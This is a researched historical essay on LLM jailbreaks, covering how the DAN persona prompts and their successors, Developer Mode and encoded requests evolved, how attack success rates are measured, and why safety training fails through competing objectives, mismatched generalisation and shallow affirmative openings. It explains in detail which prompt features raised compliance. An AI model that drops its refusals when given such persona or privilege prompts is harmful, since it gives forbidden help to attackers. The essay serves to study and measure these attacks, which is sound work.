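# The lineage of jailbreak techniques, from DAN persona prompts to Skeleton Key and optimised suffixes

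## Jailbreaks, safety training and evidence of descent

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request its safety training taught it to refuse. The term comes from the iPhone, whose owners used it for removing restrictions Apple had built into the device. People have written and traded jailbreaks for chatbots since December 2022, and the techniques now fall into a few large families: persona prompts such as DAN ("Do Anything Now"), in which the user asks the model to answer as a character without rules; prompts such as Skeleton Key, in which the user asks it to accept changed guidelines; suffixes found by an algorithm, as in the GCG attack; and automated searches that start from prompts people wrote. Some of these techniques took text or ideas from earlier ones, while others only look as if they did. Distinguishing the two cases requires a few defined terms and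 some rules of evidence.

### How a model comes to refuse

A language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. A model might receive the request "How does *Hamlet* end?" as six tokens: "How", "does", "Ham", "let", "end" and the question mark. It then computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers.

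Developers usually build such a model in stages, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. Pre-training on a huge amount of raw internet text teaches the model to predict the next token. The model also picks up content from that text, such as *Hamlet*. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on a much smaller set of ideal answers. After that, people compare answers, a separate model learns to turn their preferences into a score, and reinforcement learning pushes the chatbot towards answers that score well. Safety training is the part of this process that teaches the model to refuse certain requests.

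Suppose a developer decides that its chatbot must never give away the end of a play. The training examples would pair questions like the one about *Hamlet* with a polite refusal, and the people comparing answers would prefer that refusal to a spoiler. After enough of this training, the first words of an apology become the most likely continuation of the question. The model still contains the information about how the play ends, though, because the training was not designed to erase it. Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique*, a post on the company's security blog, describes all jailbreaks as narrowing the gap between what a model can do and what it will do.

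Restrictions can also come from a system message, which contains the developer's or operator's instructions and is placed before the user's text. A theatre might put the same chatbot on its booking page with a system message that limits it to discussing tickets. The theatre can rewrite that message in a minute, whereas changing a trained refusal means training the model again. But the model receives the theatre's instructions and the visitor's question as one sequence of tokens. NIST traces many security problems in language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for instructions and data.

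### Jailbreak and prompt injection

Many people say "prompt injection" when they mean a jailbreak. Willison (2024), the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, objected to this in a post titled *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. His definitions, reprinted in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, distinguish the two by their target. Prompt injection targets an application that combines a developer's trusted prompt with untrusted text, while jailbreaking targets the safety filters inside the model itself. An attack that doesn't involve combining trusted and untrusted text is not prompt injection. The name "prompt injection" alludes to SQL injection, an older attack on databases in which a visitor's input runs as a command.

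In a prompt injection, a hostile instruction reaches an application through text it processes. Suppose a student asks an assistant with web access to summarise a page about *Hamlet*, and the page's owner has hidden a line on it telling any AI system to recommend his bookshop. The summary ends with an advertisement, and the student is the victim. This attack needs no jailbreak, because safety training doesn't forbid recommending a bookshop. A jailbreak targets a refusal the model has been trained to give. If the student types a prompt that gets a chatbot trained to withhold spoilers to reveal the ending, the student is the attacker. An attacker can also combine the two techniques by hiding a jailbreak in a web page. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats them as steps of one attack, in which injection delivers the instructions and jailbreaking gets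 past the model's refusal.

Microsoft nonetheless opens its post with "jailbreaks, also known as direct prompt injection attacks". "Direct" means that the attacker is the user rather than the owner of a web page or the sender of an email. The usage makes some sense because commercial chatbots commonly place a system message before the user's text, so a jailbreak typed into one also joins untrusted text to trusted text.

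The choice of label matters when tracing the lineage of jailbreaks. Brodt and colleagues begin their account of jailbreaking with 2022 prompts that told a model to disregard its earlier instructions, followed by persona prompts. The early prompts tried to override system messages, and under Willison's definitions they are prompt injections. Whether persona prompts derive from them in any way remains to be shown.

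### Exploits, payloads and access

A jailbreak usually has two parts, an exploit and a payload. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, write the resulting malicious prompt as *e* ‖ *p*. In the student's case, the payload is the question about *Hamlet* and the exploit is the clever paragraph around it. From early 2023 to 2024, the website JailbreakChat collected exploits and let users vote on them. Its most popular entry on 9 June 2023 ended in a placeholder, which visitors replaced with their own question. Because people pass on the exploit but supply their own payload, any evidence of a lineage has to come from the exploits.

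An exploit is universal if it works with many different payloads. Piet and colleagues believe that most jailbreaks in circulation are universal, because one made for a single payload takes more effort per use and doesn't help people with other requests. A jailbreak transfers if it works on a model it was not made for. An exploit can have either property without the other. For example, a prompt might work with many payloads on one chatbot but fail on all others.

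Attackers also differ in their access to the model. With white-box access, they have the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and can calculate how changing the input would shift the probabilities of the output. With black-box access, they can only send text and read the answers. Transfer makes this difference matter less because, as NIST points out, an attacker can develop an exploit on a model with public weights and then try it on a closed one.

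### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a judge counts as compliance with the forbidden request. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) represent the judge as a function that takes a response and a request and returns 1 or 0. The judge can be a person, a program that searches for certain phrases, or another language model.

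A jailbreak's measured success rate depends heavily on the judge. In an invented example, a tester attaches one exploit to questions about the endings of ten plays. A lenient judge counts every answer that contains no phrase of refusal as a success, while a strict judge counts only answers that give the ending.

| Answer | Number | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologises and declines | 3 | failure | failure |
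| Repeats the question in other words | 3 | success | failure |
| Discusses the play but not its ending | 2 | success | failure |
| Gives the ending | 2 | success | success |
| **Attack success rate** | **10** | **70%** | **20%** |

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how its answers are judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks with 50 harmful requests on three small open-weight models. One attack translated each request into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translated the answers back. A judge that checked only for refusal phrases counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%), while a language model following the written rubric of StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, counted four (2.7%). The attack ranked first of the eight under the first judge and last under the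 second. The researchers read 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

The rubric works by simple arithmetic. Let *r* be 1 if the answer is a refusal and 0 if not, and let *s* and *c* be marks from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. The score is

*z* = (1 − *r*)(*s* + *c* − 2) / 8

and Nguyen and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as a success. An answer with a 4 on both marks scores 0.75. One that only repeats the question would get the lowest marks and score 0, though it refuses nothing.

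However, judges cannot be ranked simply from lenient to strict. A third judge in the same experiment, a trained classifier, counted no successes for an attack that wraps the request in nested fiction, while the rubric counted 56 out of 150. Deciding which judge was wrong requires human labels. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on 330 answers that contained no outright refusal. About a third of the successes reported by the judge from JailbreakBench, another benchmark, were failures according to the human labels. The best of the six, JADES, which splits each request into sub-questions and scores them separately, misclassified only 3.9% of the failures as successes, an error that inflates the attack success rate.

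The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If each independent try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. When *p* is 1%, that chance is about 60% after ninety tries. Nguyen and colleagues sent their 50 requests to Llama 2, a model from 2023, with no jailbreak attached. With one answer per request, the success rate was zero under every judge. With a hundred, it was 100% under the phrase-matching judge and 50% under the rubric.

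Comparing success rates from different papers is therefore a poor way to judge which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues liken it to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. A later jailbreak with a higher published rate may not be an improvement on an earlier one, let alone a descendant of it.

### Four kinds of evidence for descent

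Descent means that a later technique took text, an idea or code from an earlier one. Convergence means that techniques arose independently but resemble each other because they exploit the same weakness.

Malware researchers face the same problem, because malware authors reuse one another's code and share toolkits. In *MalTree*, Amalan, Smaragdakis and Viering (2026) built family trees for 103,883 samples based on their similarity. They objected that nobody had checked earlier trees against dates, so those trees might show similar features rather than ancestry. Their own method reached 87% agreement with the order in which samples first arrived at VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. Jailbreaks offer less material to compare, since many consist of a paragraph or two of ordinary prose.

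Copied text or code is the strongest evidence of descent. Two people may both think of a character without rules, but they are very unlikely to write the same two hundred words with the same spelling mistake. For an automated attack, the equivalent is code reused from an earlier program or a list of old prompts that the search starts from. Dates are still needed to establish which text came first, and both texts may come from a third that nobody kept.

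The next kind of evidence is an author's acknowledgement, such as a forum post that presents a prompt as the new version of another, or a paper that names the attack it builds on. An acknowledgement can show that an idea was borrowed even when the two texts share no wording. But it depends on the author's memory and honesty, and academics often cite work they didn't use, so a mention in a survey of related work is much weaker evidence than a sentence explaining where the method came from.

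A documented route of exposure, meaning a record that the later author had the earlier technique within reach, is weaker evidence still. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of jailbreak prompts from online communities, contains many such records. One group of related prompts first appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants began to appear on other Reddit forums or on Discord, a chat platform, on 9 February. On average, prompts appeared on websites 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. These records show that a writer could have seen an earlier prompt, but not that any particular writer used it.

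The weakest evidence of descent is that two prompts are similar and the supposed ancestor appeared first. Dates can refute a claim of descent, because no prompt descends from a later one, but they cannot prove it. A prompt may also be much older than its first public copy. *Do Anything Now* reports that some Discord users asked others to keep prompts off public platforms to avoid detection.

Likeness is such poor evidence because a shared weakness is enough to produce it. Many chatbots went through similar training, and people who probe them tend to find the same soft spots. One of these is the affirmative opening, a compliant first phrase after which a refusal becomes less likely. In NIST's catalogue, people who write jailbreaks by hand ask for such an opening, and optimisation algorithms search for inputs that produce one. Borrowing would explain that resemblance, but so would two independent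 discoveries. The weight of any shared feature depends on a ratio:

P(feature | descent) / P(feature | convergence)

A feature that helps the attack work is likely to appear under both descent and convergence, so the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1. A feature that doesn't help, such as a character's name, an arbitrary number or a misspelling, is very unlikely to appear under convergence, so the ratio is large. Such features are therefore the best evidence of where a jailbreak came from.

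A technique can also have two parents. A program that generates new jailbreaks from old ones may take its text from internet forums and its search procedure from research on optimisation. The trees in *MalTree* cannot show this, because each sample has a single line of ancestors. A history of jailbreaks needs a diagram whose lines can join as well as divide, with separate evidence for every line. For example, copied wording might prove that the text came from a forum, while the only evidence for the link to the algorithm is a citation.

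## DAN and the persona prompts copied from it

### The first DAN prompt

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users began trading ways around its refusals the same day. On 4 December, Willison's *A new AI game* (2022) described a game in which the player tries to get the chatbot to suggest crimes. Reddit users were also showing one another how to give ChatGPT a role, such as a computer terminal or a teenage "mean girl" with views on Israel and the Palestinians. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023) reported both examples. A 22-year-old student who gave only his first name, Walker, told the newspaper how he came up with DAN.

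Walker said that the role-play posts had inspired him. He told Getahun (2023, *Breaking ChatGPT*) that the forum was full of "evil" versions of ChatGPT and that he wanted a neutral one that would not follow the preset restrictions. The prompt took him about an hour and a half of testing. He posted it in December as u/walkerspider, under the title "DAN is my new friend". In the prompt, the user asks ChatGPT to pretend to be an AI that can do anything and has no rules, and to keep up the act.

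Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet culture, instead credits u/Seabout with the first guide to creating DAN, dated 15 December 2022. However, the screenshot beside this claim is titled "The Human version of DAN", which makes little sense unless another DAN already existed. Its text also repeats most of walkerspider's prompt word for word, so the two cannot have been written independently.

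Kotaku's *Oh No, ChatGPT AI Has Been Jailbroken To Be More Reckless* also credits walkerspider, and reproduces a conversation in which DAN gives the date as 14 December 2022. This answer is weak evidence because ChatGPT had no web access and no knowledge of events after 2021. Still, a random guess is unlikely to have landed in the right week, and the model may have found the date in its system message. Most plausibly, Walker wrote the original on 14 or 15 December and u/Seabout adapted it soon afterwards. But two of the three press reports that credit Walker rely largely on his own account.

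Persona prompts may not derive from the 2022 prompts that told a model to disregard its earlier instructions, which Brodt and colleagues place first in their history. Walker named harmless role-play as his source, and neither interview mentions the override prompts. He may have seen some, since Getahun reports that in ChatGPT's earliest days users could get forbidden answers by asking it to ignore its rules. *Do Anything Now* mapped prompts by meaning and found that most jailbreaks fell close to ordinary prompts about games, players and stories. This similarity gives some indirect support to a role-play origin, but Walker's own statement is better evidence.

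### What later versions added

Within days, some users found that Walker's prompt had stopped working. Others reworded it until it worked again and numbered the results like software releases. Anyone could claim the next number, so the series had many authors.

| Version | Date | Credited author | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mid-December 2022 | u/walkerspider | Persona without rules, paired answers |
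| 2.0 | 16 December 2022 | u/AfSchool | A "patch" for problems with the original |
| 2.5 | Not given | u/sinwarrior | Avoided words that made ChatGPT drop the role |
| 3.0 | 9 January 2023 | David Blunk | Not described |
| 5.0 | 4 February 2023 | u/SessionGloomy | Token penalty |
| 6.0 | 7 February 2023 | Not given | Revised rules for the token game |
| SAM ("Simple DAN") | 7 February 2023 | Not given | Cut to a few lines |

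From the start, DAN users asked for two replies to every question, one from ChatGPT as usual and one from DAN. In walkerspider's example, ChatGPT first replied that it could not know the date, and DAN then gave one. The prompt also included a phrase, "Stay in character!", for the user to say when DAN began to sound like ChatGPT.

DAN 5.0 turned the role into a game in which DAN started with 35 tokens, lost four for every refusal and would die on reaching zero. These tokens were invented points, unrelated to the tokens in which a model reads text, and the user could not carry out the threat. The Reddit user u/SessionGloomy claimed that the token system scared ChatGPT into submission, and many other users reported success. Journalists had less success. In Pirate Wires' *How To 'Jailbreak' ChatGPT With The DAN 5.0 Prompt*, ChatGPT played the character and even sounded afraid, but would not help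 steal candy from a gas station. According to Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies*, ChatGPT agreed to play DAN on 7 February and then refused two requests "even as DAN".

DAN 5.0's author wrote that it was modelled on the opening of DAN 2.0, and the wording confirms that it belongs to the series. Know Your Meme's *Who (or What) Is ChatGPT Dan?* reproduces the December text and 5.0, which share whole sentences in the same order. One is the promise that DAN can tell the user the date and time. That promise made sense in walkerspider's first demonstration but is no use to someone who wants a violent story, so its presence in 5.0 suggests copying.

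"Developer Mode" prompts, which appeared in the same week as DAN 5.0, instead claim that ChatGPT is running in a mode for developers where OpenAI's content policies do not apply. Researchers call this privilege escalation, after the computer-security term for gaining rights reserved for an administrator, although the prompt only adds text to the input and does not change the software. The simplest of these prompts are barely persona prompts, because the model can keep its own name.

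But most prompt writers combined the two ideas. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) sorted 78 prompts from JailbreakChat, the website where users voted on exploits, by technique and found some form of pretending in 76. Their percentages imply that 14 prompts claimed special privileges, and all but one of those also relied on pretending. The exception was a short prompt that directly asked ChatGPT to simulate Developer Mode.

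### Sorting 1,405 jailbreaks by their wording

*Do Anything Now* covers prompts beyond the versions that reached the press. It collected 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023, from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two published datasets. It identified 1,405 of these (9.3%) as jailbreaks, relying mainly on labels that users had attached, followed by a manual check. Three people independently labelled a sample of 400 and nearly always agreed (Fleiss' kappa was 0.925, where 1 is perfect agreement). The jailbreak set therefore consists of prompts that people presented as jailbreaks, whether or not they worked.

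To find groups with similar wording, the researchers compared every pair by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The distance between "play" and "playhouse" is 5, because five letters have to be added. A raw distance is hard to interpret, since five changes would be trivial in a prompt of two thousand characters. Dividing by the length of the longer text gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

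*s*(*a*, *b*) = 1 − *d*(*a*, *b*) / max(|*a*|, |*b*|)

Here *d* is the distance and |*a*| is the number of characters in *a*. For "play" and "playhouse", the similarity is 1 − 5/9, or about 0.44. Another common way to scale the distance is to divide it by the combined length of the two texts, which gives 1 − 5/13, or about 0.62.

The choice of formula matters because the researchers linked two prompts only if their similarity exceeded 0.5. The first formula would leave "play" and "playhouse" unconnected, while the second would link them. The paper's description of its method gives the threshold but not the scaling, so it is unclear which formula produced its prompt families. The threshold kept 0.457% of all possible links, or about 4,500 out of 986,310. The Louvain algorithm then divided this network into groups with more internal links than chance would produce.

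The result was 131 families of prompts, which the paper calls "communities". About nine in ten contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families lasted 42 days and involved two accounts, while the larger ones lasted 208 days and involved 24 accounts.

A family in this sense is a group of similar texts, and the grouping does not show which was copied from which. Two prompts can also fall into different families even if one was copied whole into the other. An average prompt has 426 tokens in the "Basic" family and 934 in the "Advanced" family. If the average Advanced prompt contained the whole of the average Basic one, the first formula would give a similarity of about 0.46, just under the threshold, assuming characters and tokens are roughly proportional.

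### Four families compared

The researchers named the eleven largest families after reading them. Four show how far writers moved from the December prompt.

| Family | What the user asks for | First and last seen in 2023 | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | A character called DAN who need not follow the rules | 8 January – 11 October | 39 |
| Advanced | Developer Mode, combined with several other devices | 8 February – 15 November | 40 |
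| Opposite | Two roles, the second of which contradicts the first | 8 January – 20 August | 14 |
| Virtualization | A fictional world, with the other devices placed inside it | 28 February – 7 May | 7 |

The "Basic" family contains DAN and its close variants, but the prompt nearest its centre is not Walker's original. This central prompt includes a token game, this time with ten tokens and a penalty of five, so it probably dates from after DAN 5.0. Both it and DAN 5.0 contain the words "insert x" where an author apparently meant to put an example. Like a copied spelling mistake, this shared error shows that the two prompts have a common line of descent.

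"Opposite" prompts develop the paired answers of the first DAN prompt. They ask for an ordinary reply and then one that consistently opposes it, where the DAN prompt asked for an ordinary reply and then DAN's. The family's ten most distinctive terms include "betterdan", which is stronger evidence of borrowing than the paired answers alone. Google's Perspective tool, which scores text for toxicity, marked more than 13% of the answers to "Opposite" prompts as toxic, compared with 0.01% for "Basic" prompts. The most distinctive terms of the "Virtualization" family also include "dan", which suggests that its writers put an existing character into a new setting.

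The origin of the "Advanced" family is less clear. Its prompts add an order to ignore earlier instructions, a claim that the model's knowledge is out of date, and a demand that it invent answers it doesn't have. DAN 5.0 also demands invented answers, and the order to ignore instructions resembles the override prompts of 2022. Either feature could have been copied, but both are useful enough that attackers could have come up with them independently, so the similarities are weak evidence of copying. The family's ten most distinctive terms all concern Developer Mode rather than DAN. The Developer Mode prompts may derive from both an earlier persona prompt and a prompt injection, but the evidence establishes neither source.

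### From forums to websites

The earliest "Basic" prompt in the collection dates from 8 January 2023, 24 days after the post that Know Your Meme dates to 15 December. The gap is best explained by how the researchers chose their material. The December posts appeared on r/ChatGPT. The researchers searched that forum from its creation, but the prompts they extracted from it begin in February 2023. They kept posts with a jailbreak label and extracted prompts set out in a standard format, such as a table. An informal December post could easily have failed to meet these criteria. Their first "Basic" prompt comes from r/ChatGPTPromptGenius, a smaller forum for which the collection starts in December.

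This also makes the average lag of 23 days between Reddit or Discord and the websites less reliable, because the lag is counted from a family's first appearance in the data, and DAN first appears there about 23 days late. The order of the platforms is more certain. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied 62% to 100% of each month's jailbreaks. From September onwards, more than three-quarters came from websites, mainly FlowGPT, where users publish prompts of every kind. Some families reached the open web slowly, perhaps because members of closed Discord servers asked one another to keep prompts private. The "Anarchy" family, which tries to elicit amoral answers, took 109 days to spread from Discord to a website and 142 to reach Reddit.

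The 1,405 jailbreaks came from 803 user accounts, of which 632 shared only one. The researchers take this as a sign that most contributors were amateurs. Only 28 accounts worked on jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and they shared nine each on average. The most active, a Discord user, refined and shared 36 prompts on three servers between February and October 2023, and quickly moved them from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. A user this active could easily carry wording from one prompt family to another, but the published totals don't show whether this one did.

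### How often the prompts worked in 2023

The researchers then tested 55 prompts, five from each of the eleven largest families. They had GPT-4 write 30 questions on each of 13 topics restricted by OpenAI's usage policy, and put each question to a model five times with each prompt, for a total of 107,250 test inputs. An answer that described the subject without answering the question counted as a failure. The models are all from 2023, and the results apply only to them.

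| Model | No jailbreak | Average of 55 prompts | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

The first column shows that many of the "forbidden" questions needed no jailbreak. GPT-3.5 answered 96.7% of the questions about political lobbying without a jailbreak and 89.6% with one. The persona sometimes caused refusals, as when one character declined to write campaign emails because its role had a different purpose. Dolly rarely refused, so there was hardly any safety training to get around.

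The prompts' effect is clearer on topics that GPT-3.5 usually refused. Without a jailbreak, it answered 5.3% of the questions about illegal activity and 0.7% of those about fraud. The 55 prompts raised these rates to averages of 51.7% and 63.2%, and the best prompt reached 100% on both. Across all topics, the best "Advanced" prompt succeeded in 99.4% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and 98.9% on GPT-4, so claiming a privilege could work as well as inventing a character. Success rates varied widely between prompts. On GPT-3.5, fifteen of the 55 exceeded 95%, but eighteen did not get above 80%.

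The researchers suggest that large families grew because their prompts worked, but their own comparison only modestly supports this. A sample of 129 prompts from the smaller families had an average success rate of 64.4% on GPT-3.5, barely below the large families' 68.5%, and 16 of them succeeded in more than 95% of attempts. A prompt could evidently work very well without becoming popular. A memorable name and an early start may have helped DAN as much as its success rate did.

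### Did bans drive the new versions?

Liu and colleagues tested the DAN series in the spring of 2023. They wrote 40 questions on eight topics, asked each question five times with each of their 78 prompts, and judged the answers by hand. DAN 5.0 succeeded 93 times, 7.0 succeeded 196 times, 8.6 succeeded 197 times and 9.0 succeeded 200 times. They describe the last result as success in every attempt, so the counts must be out of 200, the number of attempts per prompt on one model. They tested both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 but don't specify which one these counts describe.

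The totals understate how much DAN improved between versions, because every prompt in the study succeeded every time on two of the eight topics, political campaigning and government decisions. Those two topics gave each version 50 successes. On the other six, DAN 5.0 succeeded in 43 of 150 attempts (29%), while 7.0 succeeded in 97%, 8.6 in 98% and 9.0 in 100%. Almost all of the gain came between 5.0 and 7.0, which left the later versions little room to improve.

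Liu and colleagues attribute the trend to OpenAI gradually noticing and blocking the older patterns, which forced users to write new ones. The history of the early versions partly fits this explanation. Walker and other users suspected that OpenAI was closing the loopholes they found, and before DAN 5.0 they noticed that asking ChatGPT to "pretend" was no longer enough. The Washington Post also reports that OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had described weekly updates to ChatGPT's model. But OpenAI declined to comment on DAN, so the company has not confirmed that any update targeted it.

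The test results don't show which explanation is right, because they would look the same if later authors had simply written better prompts. To tell the two apart, we would need DAN 5.0's success rate from early February, before any ban on it, but Liu and colleagues did not test it until months later. Their dates don't help either, because they list 5.0, 7.0 and 8.6 under 25 February 2023, three weeks after 5.0 appeared on Reddit. That may be when JailbreakChat added the prompts. It does seem unlikely that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to ignore the name DAN, a possibility Reddit users raised in early February, because prompts that still had the name in their titles later succeeded almost every time.

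Chance could also make a working prompt look banned. If a prompt works 70% of the time, a user who tries it three times has a 2.7% chance (0.3³) of seeing it fail every time. Among a thousand such users, about 27 would see only failures, and a few complaints on a forum could convince the others that OpenAI had blocked the prompt. DAN 2.0 appeared one day after the first dated DAN post, which left little time for a deliberate countermeasure.

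The people who wrote new versions gave other reasons. U/SessionGloomy told Getahun that 5.0 was a fun task and a way to see whether it could get past the filters and how popular the post would be compared with those of other DAN makers. One creator told the magazine Inverse that part of the aim was to "join the leagues" of DAN creators. Fortune (2023) profiled Alex Albert, a computer science student and prolific jailbreak writer who treated each refusal as a puzzle. Such competition produces new versions whether or not the old ones still work. It also explains SAM more easily than bans do, because SAM's selling point, according to Futurism's *DAN vs ChatGPT*, was that it needed only a few lines.

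A better test of the ban theory is to try the same prompts on successive versions of one model. *Do Anything Now* did this with GPT-3.5 and found that the prompts' success rate barely changed between March and June 2023, then fell steeply in November. OpenAI seems to have acted against these prompts at some point, but it is unlikely that it was steadily blocking them between March and June as users wrote new versions. The retest does not cover December 2022 to February 2023, when users wrote most of the numbered DANs.

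## Why persona prompts worked

### Two ways for safety training to fail

In 2023, chatbots would often answer a question they otherwise refused if the user added a persona prompt. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes for such failures.

They call the first cause competing objectives. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These objectives rarely conflict, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes a refusal an unlikely continuation of the text or a breach of a harmless-looking instruction. Suppose the student who wants the ending of *Hamlet* asks the chatbot to play a gossiping theatre usher. Training rewarded the model for following harmless instructions like this one, but a gossiping usher would give away the ending.

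The other cause, mismatched generalisation, arises because pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. An attacker can put a request in a form the model understands but its safety training never included. The student might write the question in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. A large model can learn Base64 from the web, but if its safety training only showed refusals of questions in plain English, it may not refuse the encoded one.

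Under competing objectives, safety training still favours a refusal but a stronger objective outweighs it, whereas under mismatched generalisation it has almost no effect. Adding encoded questions to the safety training should close the Base64 gap, at least until someone finds another encoding. But Wei and colleagues argue that more data or a larger model would not resolve competing objectives, because developers train the model to pursue the objectives that conflict.

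"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" classes DAN under competing objectives. The prompt's many instructions for playing the character exploit the model's training to follow instructions. It also asks for answers that begin with the character's name, which exploits pre-training, because a refusal is unlikely to follow the name of a character who never refuses. DAN may also have worked because early safety training contained few examples of role-play.

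### Persona prompts against encoded requests

Wei and colleagues compared 30 methods, including controls, on three models released in March and April 2023. They used 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. They labelled each answer by hand as a refusal, an on-topic response or unclear, but did not grade its quality. The methods included four popular prompts from JailbreakChat that used role-play similar to DAN's, though not DAN itself. The table gives the share of on-topic responses for three of these prompts, for Base64 and for the requests alone.

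| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| AIM, an amoral character inside a story | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Developer Mode | 78% | 53% | 0% |
| Developer Mode with a rant | 97% | 50% | 9% |
| Base64 | 3% | 34% | 38% |

The difference between the causes is clearest in the two OpenAI models. Role-play worked better on the weaker one, GPT-3.5 Turbo, while Base64 worked only on GPT-4. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually could not read the encoded request, and 91% of its answers to Base64 prompts were unclear. Attacks that exploit mismatched generalisation need a model that can understand the disguised request, but almost any chatbot that follows instructions can play a character.

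Results from Claude v1.3 make DAN harder to classify. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role-play, and they report that every role-play attack failed, although their own results show three successes in 32 for one Developer Mode prompt. Claude also refused a harmless control request when it came inside these prompts, so the training seems to have taught it to reject the format whatever the request. The new examples may have covered a kind of prompt that earlier safety training had missed, or they may have strengthened refusal enough to outweigh the model's tendency to follow instructions. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and DAN could well have relied on both weaknesses.

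Wei and colleagues also changed single features of a prompt to see whether they mattered. On GPT-4, asking for an enthusiastic opening produced on-topic responses to seven of the 32 requests, while asking for a neutral greeting produced two. Chance could plausibly explain that difference. Forbidding common refusal phrases succeeded eight times, while encouraging them never succeeded.

The strongest attack combined several techniques and succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude. On a second set of 317 requests, which Wei and colleagues did not look at until they had collected the answers, it succeeded on 93% and 87%. AIM succeeded on 86% with GPT-4 and again failed every time with Claude.

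Wei and colleagues could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained the models, so they described their results as "indirect confirmation" of the two causes. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called this explanation a "prominent hypothesis".

### The affirmative opening

A model chooses each token in light of the tokens it has already written, so the start of an answer affects everything after it. The probability of a forbidden answer that starts with a given opening is

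P(answer | request) = P(opening | request) × P(rest | request, opening)

Suppose a chatbot trained to withhold spoilers begins its reply with "Of course" once in every 200 questions about *Hamlet*, and gives away the ending in 90% of those replies. The chance that a reply both begins this way and gives away the ending is 0.005 × 0.9, or 0.45%. If a jailbreak raises the chance of "Of course" to 60%, the chance of both rises to 54%, even though the chance of a spoiler after "Of course" is still 90%.

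A persona prompt can raise the chance of an affirmative opening by prescribing the character's first words or tone. DAN's paired answers may also have helped by letting the model refuse in the ordinary ChatGPT reply and then begin a new answer under DAN's name. Similarly, the Developer Mode prompt with a rant has the model first defend OpenAI's content policy and then write a supplied sentence that dismisses it. However, Wei and colleagues did not test the paired format separately, so its contribution is unknown.

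Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how far into an answer the effect of safety training reaches. They took 330 harmful requests with a harmful answer to each, and fed them to the safety-trained and untrained ("base") versions of two small models, Llama 2 and Gemma. At each position *k* in the answer, they compared the two versions' predictions for the next token by their Kullback–Leibler divergence:

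*D*ₖ = Σ P_safe(*v*) log [P_safe(*v*) / P_base(*v*)]

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, and both probabilities depend on the request and the first *k* − 1 tokens of the answer. The divergence is zero if the two versions assign the same probability to every token. With only two possible tokens, if safety training raised the probability of the one that begins an apology from 10% to 90%, the divergence would be about 1.76 (using natural logarithms).

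For both models, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained model predicted the rest of it much as the base model did. Qi and colleagues call this "shallow safety alignment".

The researchers then tested how much the opening words of an answer affected the rest. Base Llama 2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when they made every answer start with "I apologize, but I cannot". Safety-trained Llama 2 almost never answered the requests by itself, but it gave harmful answers to 42.1% of them when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and to 57.0% when they supplied forty.

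Ordinary safety training teaches a model little about refusing beyond the opening of a reply. People who write example answers don't produce half of a harmful reply and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model generates, so once nearly all of these begin with a refusal, training rarely penalises what the model would have written after a different opening.

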